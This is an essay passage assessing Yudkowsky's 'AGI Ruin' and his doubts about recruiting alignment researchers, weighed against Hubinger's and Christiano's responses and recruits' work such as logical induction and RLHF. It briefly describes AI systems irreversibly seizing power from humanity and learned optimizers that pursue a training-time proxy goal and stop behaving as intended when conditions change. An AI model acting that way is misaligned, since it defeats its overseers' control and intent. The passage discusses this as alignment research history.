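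### The people Yudkowsky had to persuade

In 2009 Yudkowsky hoped to create people who could reason well enough to help with AI. In June 2022 he judged the results in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. Most of the list concerns the technical problem, but near the end he says the field has selected researchers who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

His complaint about recruitment is more specific. He wrote that he had worked out the dangers "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had prompted him. He doubted that anyone who had waited for another person's persuasive argument would do real alignment work. In his view, reading his list could not make someone a core researcher, because the test was whether they could have written it unprompted. He had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, but after 21 years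 he was still the one writing it.

The reasoning behind this is better than its tone. If the first serious mistake with a powerful AI kills everyone, alignment researchers can't learn from it, so they have to notice problems in advance. Someone who saw the danger only after reading 300 essays about it has not shown that they can do this. Yudkowsky also doubted that money could fix the problem, because offering famous scientists $5 million each would bring in people who had proved themselves in fields where they could quickly find out whether they were right. That is also a fair objection to recruiting olympiad medalists, who proved themselves on problems with known answers.

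But almost nobody younger than Yudkowsky can pass his test. Once he had published the argument, a capable person interested in AI was likely to come across it, and after that nobody could tell whether they would have thought of it alone. A recruiter who applied the test in 1999 would also have turned away Yudkowsky himself, who spent several years trying to build a superintelligence before he saw why it would probably kill everyone.

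Evan Hubinger disputed the claim that nobody else had written these things down. In a comment on the list, he said that he, Christiano, Scott Garrabrant or the alignment researcher Richard Ngo had already published each of its core technical ideas in a different form. He gave references for the points, then picked three at random to check. This answers the claim that only Yudkowsky could have had the ideas. Yudkowsky could still say that combining them into a single case takes a different ability, and that all four had read him first.

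Christiano replied at length in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, beginning with 19 points of agreement. One was that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. In a later comment he put the risk of such a loss of control at about 20%, not 99.99%. He also granted that the list did rhetorical and teaching work that others weren't doing. If that was what made it unusual, the fact that nobody else had produced it is better evidence of who writes well than of who can do research.

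The recruits' work is a better guide than arguments about who could have written a list. Garrabrant came to MIRI through its 2015 workshops and summer program. The next year he, Taylor, Soares and two others published "Logical Induction", on Fallenstein's old problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The paper solved a good part of this problem, which the institute had asked for help with. Its method treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where a claim priced at 60 cents pays a dollar if it turns out to be true. The method sets the prices so that no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably quickly can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. As a result, if a computer can quickly spot a pattern in which claims are true, the prices eventually reflect that pattern, often long before anyone has a proof.

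Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others published "Risks from Learned Optimization" in 2019. They considered what happens when training, which searches for a system that scores well, finds a system that also performs searches. That system may pursue a goal that happened to produce good scores in training, and stop behaving as intended once conditions change. The idea owes much to the analogy with evolution in *Thou Art Godshatter*, but the paper described how machine learning could fail in this way and what makes the failure more or less likely. Its term "inner alignment" became standard, and Yudkowsky used it in *AGI Ruin*.

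Christiano's best-known contribution is harder to classify as helping safety or speeding up AI. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the better one. A second network learned to predict the choices and rewarded the robot accordingly. The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn GPT into a helpful assistant, which made models easier to control and ChatGPT possible. Someone who thinks the AI race is the main danger could count this as the most harmful thing an alignment researcher has done.

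None of this has solved alignment, and Yudkowsky could say that he never doubted his recruits would write good papers. But if the standard is solving alignment, his own research failed too, and MIRI admitted in 2020 that its main program had failed. In science, one person often points out a problem and another solves it. Andrew Wiles learned about Fermat's last theorem from a library book when he was ten, and nobody thinks less of his proof because someone else posed the problem. This comparison only partly supports the recruits, because Fermat had stated his problem in a sentence, while much of the work in alignment is finding out what the problem is. The recruits did some of that work too, for example on learned optimization.

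Even in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people, especially if they are in their twenties, really interested and "have done their reading", are more likely than a random person to make a core contribution. He doesn't say what they should have read.
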